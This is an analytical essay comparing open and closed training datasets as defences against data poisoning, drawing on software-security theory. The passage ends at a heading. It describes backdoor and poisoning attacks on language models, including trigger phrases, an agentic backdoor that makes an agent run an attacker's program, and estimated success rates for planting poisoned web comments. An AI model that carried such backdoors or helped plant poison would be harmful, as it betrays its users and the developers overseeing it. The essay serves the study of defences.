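# Does opening training datasets help defenders or attackers more?

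## State what is open, to whom, and against which attacker

Developers train language models on datasets, which are collections of text written by people or by other models. Many of these datasets are public. Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and data, hosts more than 100,000 of them, according to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025).

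People disagree about whether this openness protects models from tampering. Supporters borrow the many-eyes argument from open-source software, which holds that flaws are found sooner when anyone can look for them. LAION (2024), a German non-profit that publishes very large image datasets, defended its open approach by saying that it "empowers anyone to inspect and see what's inside". Others worry that attackers can also study the datasets that developers reuse most, find the easiest way to tamper with them, and sometimes contribute data themselves. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that no level of transparency is always best for users.

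A general answer about "open data" can't settle a particular case, because the term covers several arrangements. Some let strangers change the data, while others only let them see it.

### How training works, and where poison enters

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web, called the pretraining corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) pretrained its Olmo 3 family of models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Ai2 then trained them on 100 billion tokens of selected material on mathematics, code and general knowledge.

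At this point the model can continue a text but is poor at doing what a user asks, so the developer trains it on an instruction dataset, which pairs prompts with example answers. The larger "thinking" version of Olmo 3 used about 2.25 million such examples. The developer then uses a preference dataset, which contains pairs of answers to the same prompt with the better one marked, to train the model to favour the better answers. For Olmo 3, the team paired answers from a capable model, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, with deliberately worse ones. The developer then applies reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that pass a check, such as code that runs correctly.

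Data poisoning means placing or altering examples in any of these datasets so that a model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. Those examples are called the poison. Some poison changes what every user gets, while other poison plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the two by whether the attack needs anything in the input once the model is in use.

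In an invented record from an instruction dataset, the prompt asks which savings account would suit a student, and the answer compares fees and interest at several banks. A poisoned version adds the odd phrase "under a copper moon" to the prompt, and its answer recommends Northgate Bank without mentioning any other. A model trained on enough records like this might recommend Northgate when a prompt contains the phrase and give balanced advice otherwise. If the poisoned records lacked the phrase, the model might favour Northgate all the time. In a preference dataset, the attacker would not have to write an answer, because moving the "preferred" mark from the balanced answer to the Northgate one would have the same effect.

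Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the version without a trigger in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They pretrained small models on data in which 0.001% to 0.1% of the tokens came from text favouring one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. The models shifted clearly towards the favoured company, but instruction tuning on clean data then removed much of the effect. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, and one with 709 million kept under 15%. Poisoned pretraining data therefore does not keep its full effect in the finished model, at least for this sort of belief and at these model sizes.

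Defenders can look for poison in the training data or in the trained model. A data-level defence examines, removes or rewrites examples before training, so whoever runs it needs the data. A model audit tests the trained model for planted or unwanted behaviour. Outsiders can attempt an audit of any model they can query, even if its developer hasn't published any training data.

### Five things that "open" can mean

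An open dataset can be as little as a list of web addresses. LAION's datasets are lists of this kind, which its *Questions, answered* page calls "simply indexes to the internet". LAION downloaded the pictures, computed how well each matched its caption, and then deleted them, so anyone who wants to train on them has to download them again. Publishers choose this form because storing billions of images is expensive and they often have no right to redistribute them.

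A fixed copy contains the data itself, so everyone who downloads the same version gets the same records. For example, *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) released a collection of 161,443 chat messages for download.

An open pipeline is the published code and settings for collecting, filtering and ordering data and for training on it. Ai2 released one for Olmo 3, together with the data for every stage, intermediate versions of the models and the training logs. The independent European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry also records that the base model's training data was released and that how it was used was documented. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes a Swiss project that trained only on openly available sources and published the scripts that rebuild its training data, along with code and intermediate models. CSCS (2026), the Swiss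 supercomputing centre that hosted the training, again calls the model fully open in version 1.5, released in July 2026.

A dataset that anyone can read may still not be licensed for reuse. Ettinger and colleagues dropped instruction examples whose licences were unclear or barred commercial use, and the Apertus team also filtered its tuning data by licence. Anyone could inspect the records that these two projects declined to train on.

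Permission to contribute is another kind of openness. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote and ranked the OpenAssistant messages through a website. WildChat, a dataset of a million real conversations with ChatGPT, came from offering people free access to the chatbot in exchange for consent to collect their chats, according to Ai2's *Open technologies* page. These ordinary users supplied training material by asking the chatbot questions.

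### Read access and write access

Read access is permission to download and inspect a dataset. Write access is any means, permitted or not, of adding to or changing its contents. An attacker needs write access to poison a dataset, however much of it they can read. Arguments about openness are mostly about read access, and they go wrong when they assume that one kind of access comes with the other.

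OpenAssistant opened its dataset first to writers and then to readers. While the project was collecting data, volunteers could write messages under some supervision. The system dropped messages that several users had flagged as spam, and moderators could delete everything a given user had posted. A small group of heavy users wrote a significant share of the messages, and Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some contributors may have used automated tools. After the release, anyone could read the published copy, but outsiders could no longer add to it.

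LAION's published lists, by contrast, stayed fixed while the web pages they pointed to could change hands, because domain names lapse and anyone can buy a lapsed one. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or in COYO-700M, a similar dataset. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they examined. They knew of no real attack of this kind. Still, this is about the clearest case against openness, because an attacker could use the list to find which domains to buy in order to change the data.

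The remedy left the lists public. A publisher can attach a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, to each address. If the file has changed, the hash no longer matches and the user's software discards the file. Harmless changes such as resizing also break the match, so users lose some good images. Six of the ten datasets adopted the check. LAION computed hashes for its five-billion-image dataset in early 2023, after the study, and relies on them in the current version, Re-LAION-5B.

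Fixed copies are also vulnerable when they are made. Wikipedia's editors revert most vandalism within minutes, but the site's official snapshots are made by copying articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could time a malicious edit to just before an article is copied, and the edit would stay in the snapshot after editors had removed it from the live page.

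Write access also spreads when projects reuse each other's data. The larger thinking version of Olmo 3 took 76,209 prompts from WildChat and 6,647 from OpenAssistant, so people who had typed questions into a free chatbot supplied text to a new model. They influenced only the prompts, because Ai2 used another model, DeepSeek R1, to generate new answers. DeepSeek has not published R1's training data. An open dataset can therefore contain a great deal of text from a model whose own training outsiders cannot examine.

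| Dataset or project | What the publisher released | Who can read the data | Who could write to it | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-LAION-5B | A list of 5.5 billion image addresses with captions | Anyone who registers | Whoever controls the listed websites, unless the user checks hashes | LAION |
| OpenAssistant Conversations | A fixed copy | Anyone | Over 13,500 volunteers, during collection | Kilcher and colleagues |
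| Olmo 3 | Fixed copies for every stage and an open pipeline | Anyone | Authors of crawled pages, contributors to reused datasets, the models that wrote answers | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Apertus | Scripts that rebuild the data and an open pipeline | Anyone able to run the scripts | Authors of crawled pages, contributors to reused datasets | Hernández-Cano and colleagues |
| Qwen 3 | Model weights only | Nobody outside Alibaba | Unknown to outsiders | Zingg and colleagues |

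Commercial models usually fall in the last row. Closing the data removes read access but leaves write access unchanged, and outsiders can no longer see who had write access.

### Three attackers

Zingg and colleagues distinguish attackers by where they stand in relation to the developer, and three of their types matter for poisoning.

An outsider has no access to the developer's systems and plants data where a developer may collect it. Goldblum and colleagues separate outsiders who leave corrupted material on the web for collectors to find from those who submit it directly, as a hostile OpenAssistant volunteer could have done. The patient sort, who only leaves material lying about, does not need the data to be open. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for an attacker who does nothing but post in public comment boxes. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. In a simulation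 that posted nothing to live sites, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of web pages into plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove poor material. Multiplying the three gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13% for an attempt on a page drawn at random. That treats every page with comments as one where the attacker can post, which is generous to the attacker. It is a low rate per page, but the whole of Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's pretraining corpus.

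A closed developer who crawls the same web faces the same outside attacker, but that attacker cannot tell which pages the developer used or test an attack against the actual filters. Graf and colleagues could measure how often planted comments survive filtering because Ai2 had published its filters, and an attacker could run the same tools. Closure also hinders defenders, since no one outside the developer's organization can search the corpus for planted comments.

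An insider works for the developer and already has access to the data, the code or the model. Zingg and colleagues give the example of an engineer who adds poisoned tuning data so that a model writes insecure code more often. Such a person learns little from published data. But if the company publishes the same records it trained on, outside readers can also check them for poison. If the data is closed, only the company's internal controls can catch it.

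A dishonest developer both trains the model and reports how it was trained. If the data stays closed, users can judge the model only by its behaviour. If the developer claims to publish everything, it must either hide the poison among the published records or publish records other than the ones it used, and outsiders currently have no practical way to rule that out for a large model. How much harder openness makes this attack depends on how well people inspect the data.

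### Three decisions, three comparisons

The right comparison for a publisher deciding whether to release an existing dataset is between that dataset open and the same dataset closed. The records and the people who wrote them are the same in both cases. Release changes who can read the data and may give someone a new way to write to it.

A developer deciding what to train on compares two datasets, perhaps an open public one and a closed one from a contractor. These also differ in who wrote them, how carefully they were checked and what they cover, and any of these differences may matter more than openness.

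An official deciding whether to require disclosure compares an industry under the rule with the same industry without it, and developers may change their datasets in response to the rule. Zingg and colleagues note that NVIDIA already withholds part of the training data for its Nemotron 3 models because it lacks the right to redistribute it. Under a strict rule, a company in that position might drop the material, replace it, or stop releasing models where the rule applies.

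Whether a publisher should open its dataset and whether a developer should choose an open dataset are separate questions, and they can have different answers. Suppose volunteers write a public dataset of 100,000 records, 50 of them poisoned, and public readers find and remove 20 of those, leaving 30. A contractor's closed dataset of the same size contains 5 poisoned records. A developer who knew this would choose the contractor's dataset. But the publisher of the public dataset would be wrong to conclude that it should have kept its own closed, because the volunteers would have written the same records and, without public readers, all 50 poisoned ones would still be there. A developer would also be wrong to conclude that open data is safer because public readers removed 20 poisoned records from this dataset, since the contractor's dataset still has fewer.

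A real developer would not know the figure of 5. They would see twenty reported flaws in the public dataset and none in the contractor's, even if the contractor's held five hundred. The publisher, in turn, would not know how much new poison a release attracts. In this example, release does more harm than good, by a simple count, once it attracts more than 20 new poisoned records.

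## Test the comparison with open-source software

The many-eyes argument comes from software, where people have debated openness for decades and gathered some theory and evidence. That work supports each side less strongly than the side usually claims. How far these results apply to training data depends largely on what counts as a "bug" in a dataset.

### Many eyes, and designs that survive exposure

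Programmers write software as source code, which people can read. Many companies sell only a compiled version, which is hard to read, while open-source projects also publish the source code. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1998), the programmer Eric Raymond tried to explain why publishing the source code had worked for Linux, an operating system that several thousand people around the world had built in their spare time.

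Raymond's slogan was "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." In the longer version, if a project has enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly pin down almost any problem and someone, possibly a different person, will see the fix. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, told Raymond that finding the problem was harder. The chapter *Release Early, Release Often* explains that extra people help because each tester uses the program differently and has different tools, so a bug that baffles one may be easy for another.

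Raymond also noticed that people who can read the source code send better bug reports. Someone who only runs the program describes a symptom and often leaves out how to reproduce it, while someone with the source can point to a line of code. This carries over well to data. If the invented Northgate Bank records had reached a real model, a customer could have complained only that the chatbot kept recommending one bank, while a reader of the instruction dataset could have listed the records responsible.

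But Raymond's volunteers mostly start looking because a bug has disrupted their work. Poisoned data that takes effect only when triggered disrupts almost nobody's work, so people have to look for it without any sign that something is wrong. Far fewer people will do that than will track down a crash that has just affected them.

Supporters of openness also appeal to an older idea from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, set out six conditions for a military cipher. One was that the system must not require secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without harm. The system meant the codebooks, tables and devices, while the key stayed secret and could be changed by its users. His reason was that an army that gave a secret codebook to many people could lose it in any engagement. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, argues more generally that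 any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

That is a warning against relying on secrecy, which is weaker than a case for publishing. A developer who follows it assumes that attackers may learn which sites it crawls and how it filters them, because staff leave and documents leak, but can still decline to publish either. Training data also has no obvious equivalent of a cryptographic key, a small secret that keeps the rest safe even when everyone knows how the system works. Zingg and colleagues suggest a method that might partly serve that purpose by making the choice of data unpredictable. A developer would publish a hash of its whole dataset, then use a public source of random numbers to choose which records to train on and in what order. Everyone could know the method, and the developer couldn't steer the result. They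 say researchers still need to find out whether this would reduce successful poisoning without making the model worse.

### Why openness can help both sides equally

Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under a standard model of how people find bugs, opening a system speeds up attackers and defenders by the same factor, so the effects cancel.

The model starts from the fact that testers find the easy bugs first. After ten minutes they might find a bug that shows up about every ten minutes, and after half an hour, with luck, one that shows up every 42 minutes. The bugs that remain are each rare, but there can be a lot of them. Let N be the number of bugs left after t tests, and let E be the chance that the next test hits one. If testers remove each bug as they find it and add no new ones, then

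dN/dt = −E.

Now take the quantity N + Et. Its rate of change is −E + E + t(dE/dt), which is just t(dE/dt). That is negative, because E falls as the bugs disappear. So N + Et can never rise above its starting value, N₀, the number of bugs at the beginning. It follows that

E ≤ N₀/t.

Anderson then argues that over a wide range of t the product Et stays close to a constant, K, which depends on how good the code was to begin with. This gives

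E ≈ K/t.

Doubling the testing therefore only halves the chance of a failure, which fits what engineers see in practice. Anderson notes that a large system needs at least 100,000 hours of testing before it will run for 100,000 hours between failures.

An attacker searching for a way in is running tests too, so E is also the attacker's chance of success per test. Suppose that working without the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. An hour without the source is then equivalent to 1/λ of an hour with it. Anderson's 2005 paper *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* cited an estimate that λ lies between 3 and 5 for mature software. The table uses λ = 5, K = 10 and 10,000 hours of work by the defenders.

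| Who has the source code | Defenders' work, counted in hours with the source | Attacker's chance of finding a bug per hour | Attacker's average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers and defenders | 10,000 | 10/10,000 = 0.001 | 1,000 hours |
| Defenders only | 10,000 | 1/5 × 10/10,000 = 0.0002 | 5,000 hours |
| Neither | 2,000 | 1/5 × 10/2,000 = 0.001 | 1,000 hours |

When neither side has the source, the attacker is five times slower, but the defenders have left five times as much to find. The two effects cancel for any slowdown factor λ, since (1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t.

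Secrecy looks much better when only the defenders have the source. This is the natural comparison for data, since a developer can always read its own. Anderson argues that for software this advantage soon fades. A few dozen paid testers work with the source for a year, and then tens of thousands of outsiders test the product without it. Even if λ were 100, the outsiders' work would soon outweigh the insiders'.

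This answer is weaker for data, because outsiders can't check a closed dataset at all and can only test the model trained on it. Anderson's arithmetic extends to this case. Suppose the developer's staff spend D hours checking the data either way, and outsiders spend P hours if it is open and none if it is closed. An attacker's chance per hour is K/(D + P) when the data is open and K/(λD) when it is closed. Opening the data makes the attacker's search harder only if

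P > (λ − 1)D.

With λ = 5, if staff spend 1,000 hours checking the data, outsiders would have to spend more than 4,000. Nobody knows λ for datasets, so this figure is only an illustration. But the formula implies that closing the data protects a developer very little if it hardly checks that data, because D is then small.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that in Anderson's model both sides search for flaws that neither of them put there, whereas someone who has planted poison already knows where it is. Read access mostly favours defenders once poison is inside a dataset, because it helps them find the poison and gives the person who planted it no information they need. Attackers do have to find a way in, such as a lapsed web domain on a published list or a kind of text that passes the filters. Anderson's symmetry applies to these weaknesses, which are much more like bugs because defenders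 can find and close them too, as the publishers of six datasets did when they added hashes.

### Where the symmetry breaks in practice

Anderson never claimed that open and closed systems are equally secure in the real world. The 2005 chapter compares the result to a theorem that every well-behaved auction format raises the same amount of money under ideal conditions. But when European governments auctioned mobile phone licences, small differences in the rules led to huge differences in revenue. The theorem still helped auction designers identify which conditions to worry about.

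For software, Anderson assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to work, that the bugs are independent and alike, that testers find them at random, and that each one is fixed immediately. The last assumption fails most often. According to one study Anderson cites, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating system the eighth time customers reported them. Customers also delay installing fixes, because an update can break something they depend on. Most network attacks at the time used flaws that already had fixes. A dataset publisher can delete a bad record in minutes, but every developer who downloaded the old version still has it.

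Vendors of closed systems have reasons to delay fixing flaws. Anderson's group found that security companies often kept quiet about flaws and fixed them only under outside pressure, such as television coverage. One vendor spent a nine-month grace period arguing internally about which department was to blame. Closed training data makes such delays easier because outsiders can't point to the bad records.

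Random testing is also unrealistic. Anderson compares attackers to bandits in the Wild West, who can gather their forces against any one bank while the sheriff has to defend them all. Volunteers tend to fix whatever annoys them, so an obscure component may get less attention from the whole open-source community than from a single hostile government. People who use a dataset will notice duplicates, broken formatting and wrong answers because those hurt their results, but they have less reason to notice a few dozen fluent records that recommend the wrong bank. But Anderson also notes that a large enough community may include people who are happy to do almost any odd job.

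A very large number of rare flaws favours the attacker even when both sides search equally well. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which shows up once in a billion hours. Some bug then shows up about every thousand hours, so an attacker needs about that long to find one. A defender who works for a million hours finds only about a thousand of the million bugs, so the chance that these include the one the attacker uses is roughly 1 in 1,000. Defenders of web-scale data have good reason to worry about this, since a pretraining corpus may offer many ways to attack a model and an attacker needs only one.

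Some departures from the model favour openness. People may write more careful code when they know that others will read it, which lowers K from the start. A long period without reported attacks may also be weak evidence that a closed system is secure. The processors that banks use to protect cash machine PINs were obscure for about twenty years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson judged the technology largely ineffective. A closed dataset with no reported poison could likewise contain poison that nobody has found.

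Defenders also rely on one another. According to an analysis by the economist Hal Varian, which Anderson cites, when a system's safety depends on everyone's combined effort, each participant does too little, though safety still improves as more people join. Developers who reuse a popular dataset are similarly tempted to check it too little, because each can assume that the others have checked it.

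Evidence from real software doesn't clearly favor either side. In the 2005 chapter, Anderson observed that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and therefore far more testing. Linux must have made up the gap through better code or more effective testing. Guido Schryen's 2011 comparison of 17 widely used packages found no significant difference between open and closed software in the severity of published vulnerabilities, and no visible difference in how their number grew over time. Whether flaws got fixed depended more on vendors' policies than on whether the software was open. Zingg and colleagues cite this study against the many-eyes argument, but it counts equally against the claim that secrecy protects software. The study also covers only published flaws.

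### When disclosure helps the defence

Computer security experts say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief counselor for privacy in the Clinton administration, addressed this disagreement in a 2004 article. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of the article, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, both can be right because disclosure has separate effects on attackers and defenders.

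| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

The value of secrecy depends largely on whether attackers can easily try again. Secrecy works well against a first attack, such as a raid on a base whose defences the raiders have never seen. It works badly for firewalls, mass-market software and encryption methods, which attackers can probe repeatedly until they learn what they need. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a response to Swire, agrees that secrecy makes more sense when probing is "impossible, expensive, or pointless".

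By this test, poisoning a closed pretraining corpus looks more like the raid, because an outsider may wait months for a model that shows any effect of the planted text. A published filter, like Ai2's, makes it easy to try again. This is a reason to keep some filters private, but it has little bearing on whether to publish the records themselves.

Swire also concluded that disclosure helps defenders more when many third parties use the system, nobody can warn only the friendly users, and no central authority can make users act on a warning. A popular public dataset meets all three conditions. Its publisher often can't tell who has downloaded it, so a public warning may be the only way to reach them. Popular datasets with open pipelines therefore belong in the information-sharing corner of the table, where disclosure helps both sides and one has to estimate how much it helps each.

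### Four differences between software and models

Zingg and colleagues argue that the software comparison fails for language models in four ways. They are writing about whole models, including the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Someone deciding whether to open only a dataset needs to know which of the four failures still apply.

A user who distrusts a program can often compile the published source code and compare the result with the program bit by bit. But users can't confirm that a published dataset produced a published model, because retraining a large model costs too much for almost everyone, and the same data and code would still produce different weights. This matters most when the developer may be dishonest. It matters little to a developer who downloads a public dataset and trains on it, since that developer knows what went in.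 Anyone can still read the records and report bad ones.

Patching is difficult mainly for model weights. Programmers can usually fix a software flaw by changing a few lines of code and sending out the fix through an app store or automatic updater. Developers who try to remove a flaw from a model with extra training often fail, and sometimes the training only makes the flaw harder to detect. They can be certain it is gone only if they retrain from scratch, and people who have downloaded or modified the old model may never switch. A dataset is much easier to correct, but the correction doesn't fix models already trained on it, so a reader who finds poisoned data before training helps far more than one who finds it a year later.

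Harm to third parties is also more of a concern with open weights than with open datasets. Flawed software usually harms the people running it, so they have a reason to install the fix. Zingg and colleagues contrast this with someone who gets round a model's safeguards to learn how to make a biological weapon. The victims never used the model, and the attacker has no reason to install a safer version. If the weights are public, nobody can take the old version away. A published dataset doesn't give anyone a working model. Poisoned data usually harms the model's own users, like the students steered towards Northgate, so a developer who wants to keep those users has a reason to act on reports of poisoning. But it can also harm others, for example when a poisoned coding assistant writes insecure code that ends up in a product they use.

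The last difference, low interpretability, concerns both weights and data. Researchers can't tell how a model will behave by reading its weights. They can read the data, but Zingg and colleagues argue that there is too much of it to inspect in enough depth, by hand or with automated tools, and that nobody can reliably predict how a given record will affect the model. They add that this uncertainty may also hinder attackers, who can't be sure what their poisoned data will do.

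Volume matters much more for some datasets than for others. At thirty seconds each, one person could read the 161,443 OpenAssistant messages in about 1,350 hours, or eight months of full-time work. At a minute each, the 2.25 million instruction examples for the larger thinking version of Olmo 3 would take about 21 working years, which is feasible for a team. Reading 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining data at 300 tokens a minute would take more than 180,000 working years. Zingg and colleagues count all of these as open data, but their point about size is much stronger for web text than for the smaller sets that teach a model how to answer. With the smaller sets, recognising poisoned data is a harder problem than reading it all.

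### What each side can answer

Ai2, the research group EleutherAI and Stanford's Marin project have all released models with their weights, data and pipelines. As examples of the view that transparency improves security, Zingg and colleagues cite Marin's 2025 launch announcement, Mozilla's 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* and a 2024 Lawfare essay by Parth Nobel, Alan Rozenshtein and Chinmayi Sharma, *Open-Access AI: Lessons from Open-Source Software*.

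Zingg and colleagues concede a good deal to this view. Much of what researchers know about attacks on language models came from work on models with public weights, and developers of closed models have used those findings too. Open data lets users check whether a developer trained its model on the questions of a test that it later claims the model passed. An open pipeline is mostly ordinary code, so the many-eyes argument applies to it almost unchanged. Reviewers can spot a malicious loading script, or code that feeds records to the model in a manipulative order. When someone finds a bad dataset, a public record of its origin helps establish who was responsible and speeds up the response.

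Advocates can also reasonably reply that closed models share the four differences. Outsiders can't reproduce a closed model, its developer can't easily patch it, and its dataset is just as large. The differences explain why opening a dataset improves safety less than opening source code does, but they don't show that closing it improves safety at all. Zingg and colleagues conclude that open data "does not meaningfully help" in detecting poisoned models. If that is right, the benefit is close to zero, but it doesn't follow that openness does harm. To argue for closure on security grounds, a sceptic has to show that attackers gain from publication. Zingg and colleagues' evidence for this is strongest for weights. Their evidence on poisoning mostly concerns published filters and lists of web addresses, and much less the records in a fixed copy.

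The sceptics' best reply is that people easily assume open data has been checked because anyone can check it. Zingg and colleagues deliberately discuss what users could do with open data rather than what they are likely to do, so even their lukewarm verdict describes the best case. They also point out that the EU's AI Act relaxes some duties for models under open-source licences, which may leave those models with less official scrutiny. To answer the sceptics, advocates of openness need evidence that people do inspect the data and find problems.

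The two sides also disagree about deterrence. An advocate can say that even a small risk of exposure will discourage a developer from planting something in data that it publishes. Zingg and colleagues doubt that this works when the chance of detection is low. It probably depends on the attacker, since a company or a named employee has a reputation to lose, while an anonymous volunteer risks only an account. People who keep a fixed copy of published data can also search it again years later with newer tools, and Zingg and colleagues acknowledge that a much better method of scanning for backdoors would tip the balance towards open data. But a late discovery would not help people who had already relied on the model. It might not expose the culprit either, because a developer could say that it had collected the poison from someone else, and outsiders would find it hard to prove otherwise.

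## Estimate what an attacker gains from reading a dataset and from writing to it

Sceptics of open data need to show that publishing a dataset helps attackers, and most poisoning research doesn't test that. Researchers usually assume an attacker can already place some examples in the training data, then measure how those examples affect the model. Their results are therefore mainly evidence about write access, and the implications for read access depend on how much each team assumed the attacker knew.

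An attacker who can read a dataset could learn its size, see which subjects it covers thinly and copy the style of its records. If several datasets are public, they could target the one that developers reuse most. They could also rehearse an attack by training a model on the same data, test the text they plan to plant against the publisher's filters, and later search the released dataset to see whether the text got in. Researchers have measured how much some of these abilities help an attacker, but have only assumed that the others help.

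### Knowing how large the dataset is

Earlier studies of pretraining usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. If poisoning requires a fixed share, a large corpus is hard to poison, and an attacker has to know its size to plan an attack. For a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that one kind of backdoor needs far less. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's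 output (roughly, how unpredictable the text is) by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest model's training data.

An attacker planting this backdoor would plan for the same 250 documents whatever the size of the corpus, so it matters little whether the developer publishes that size. Adding clean text doesn't dilute the poison much either. Souly and colleagues argue that a growing corpus helps the attacker, because it draws on more places where someone could plant documents.

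They found the same pattern for a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. But further training on clean text weakened that one, and they didn't test whether either backdoor would survive instruction tuning and the stages after it.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran that test on a more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used only clean data to turn each one into an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program the attacker chose. In the main experiments, poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, or about half a million short documents. One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to insert into something the agent reads. The other was an ordinary file path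 containing a particular company's name, which a user's request might already contain.

| Model size | Success with the file path | Success with the rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are measured in a way that favors the attacker, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any one of them contained the malicious command. In a single training run with the poison cut to 2,500 documents, the largest model produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts with the rare characters, compared with 20% in the matching run at 0.1% poison. So 250 documents are not always enough, and a backdoor that has to survive all the later training seems to need many more.

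It is still unknown whether that larger amount is a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the corpus, because all of these models trained on the same amount of text. If it is a fixed number, half a million documents might also be enough for the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3. If it is a fixed share, the attacker would need 59 times as many, about 30 million. Knowing the size of the corpus could therefore help with this sort of attack, though it barely helps with the gibberish one.

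### Testing planted text against published filters

By Graf and colleagues' estimate, about 0.13% of attempts to plant a comment on a randomly chosen web page would end up in the training corpus. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents there would need about

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000

attempts. Most of these would fail immediately because only 3.4% of pages have comments, and anyone can see that by visiting the page. Of the comments that do appear on a page, about 4% would reach the corpus (0.719 × 0.055), so roughly 6,300 of them would leave 250 behind.

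Both totals probably make the attack look easier than it is. The figure of 250 comes from documents that averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, and neither team showed that 250 comments of that length would have the same effect. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted posts from people without an account. They posted only to their own test sites, so they don't know how many comments real spam protection would stop. An attacker would need about 385 million attempts to plant the half-million documents in the agent experiments at the same rate of 0.13%.

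The attacker in this estimate never sees the dataset and doesn't know which pages a developer will crawl, but can run the filters that Ai2 published for Olmo 3. Of the pages carrying a planted comment, 28.8% passed rules on things like length and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed checks for English, and 47.1% of the pages that passed both steps also passed a program that scores quality. The 5.5% in the estimate is the share of pages that passed all three steps.

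Graf and colleagues also tested whether access to the filters helps an attacker. They had a language model, GPT-4.1, write comments carrying false claims, inserted the comments into simulated pages and ran the pages through the whole pipeline. They then showed the model which comments had survived and had it try again. Survival didn't rise significantly over repeated rounds, probably because the filters score whole pages and a few dozen words hardly change a page's score. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time and pages with planted comments 5.5%, a difference the researchers didn't consider meaningful.

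This directly measures one benefit of openness to an attacker, and that benefit was close to zero. But it covers only the wording of the planted text. Developers like Ai2 also publish their exact sources, which might help an attacker choose better pages, and Graf and colleagues leave open how much that would add. Perfect knowledge of the filters could raise the chance of passing them from 5.5% to at most 100%, an eighteenfold gain.

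Attackers can also use public data to rule out attacks that aren't worth trying before they spend money on them. The same team considered whether attackers could poison a corpus by buying online advertisements. They looked at more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found no advertisements in text form, because the content loads separately from the page.

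Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this on poisoned pages, claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, but strings of random characters survived in only 1.2%. Knowing whether a developer paraphrases its data would therefore also help an attacker who planned a gibberish backdoor. A developer could keep this step private and still publish the records, although readers might well recognise the paraphrased style.

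### Checking whether the text got in

An attacker can search a published corpus for their own text. If the corpus is closed, they have to wait for the model and look for signs of the poison in its behaviour. None of these teams measured how much being able to search helps an attacker, but the inclusion estimate gives a rough idea.

If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, an attacker who makes 190,000 attempts expects 250 successes, give or take about 16 (the square root of 250). To be about 98% sure of getting at least 250 without checking, they would aim for an average of 284, which takes about 218,000 attempts. Being able to check would save them roughly one attempt in eight.

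In practice, though, attempts often fail together. If a developer strips comment sections from every page, a defence that Graf and colleagues recommend, all 218,000 attempts fail at once. An attacker who searched the published corpus would see this and not repeat the campaign. In either case, the attacker gets the information only after the publisher has finalised that version of the data, so it can help only with a later version or another dataset.

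### Choosing a target, copying its style and rehearsing

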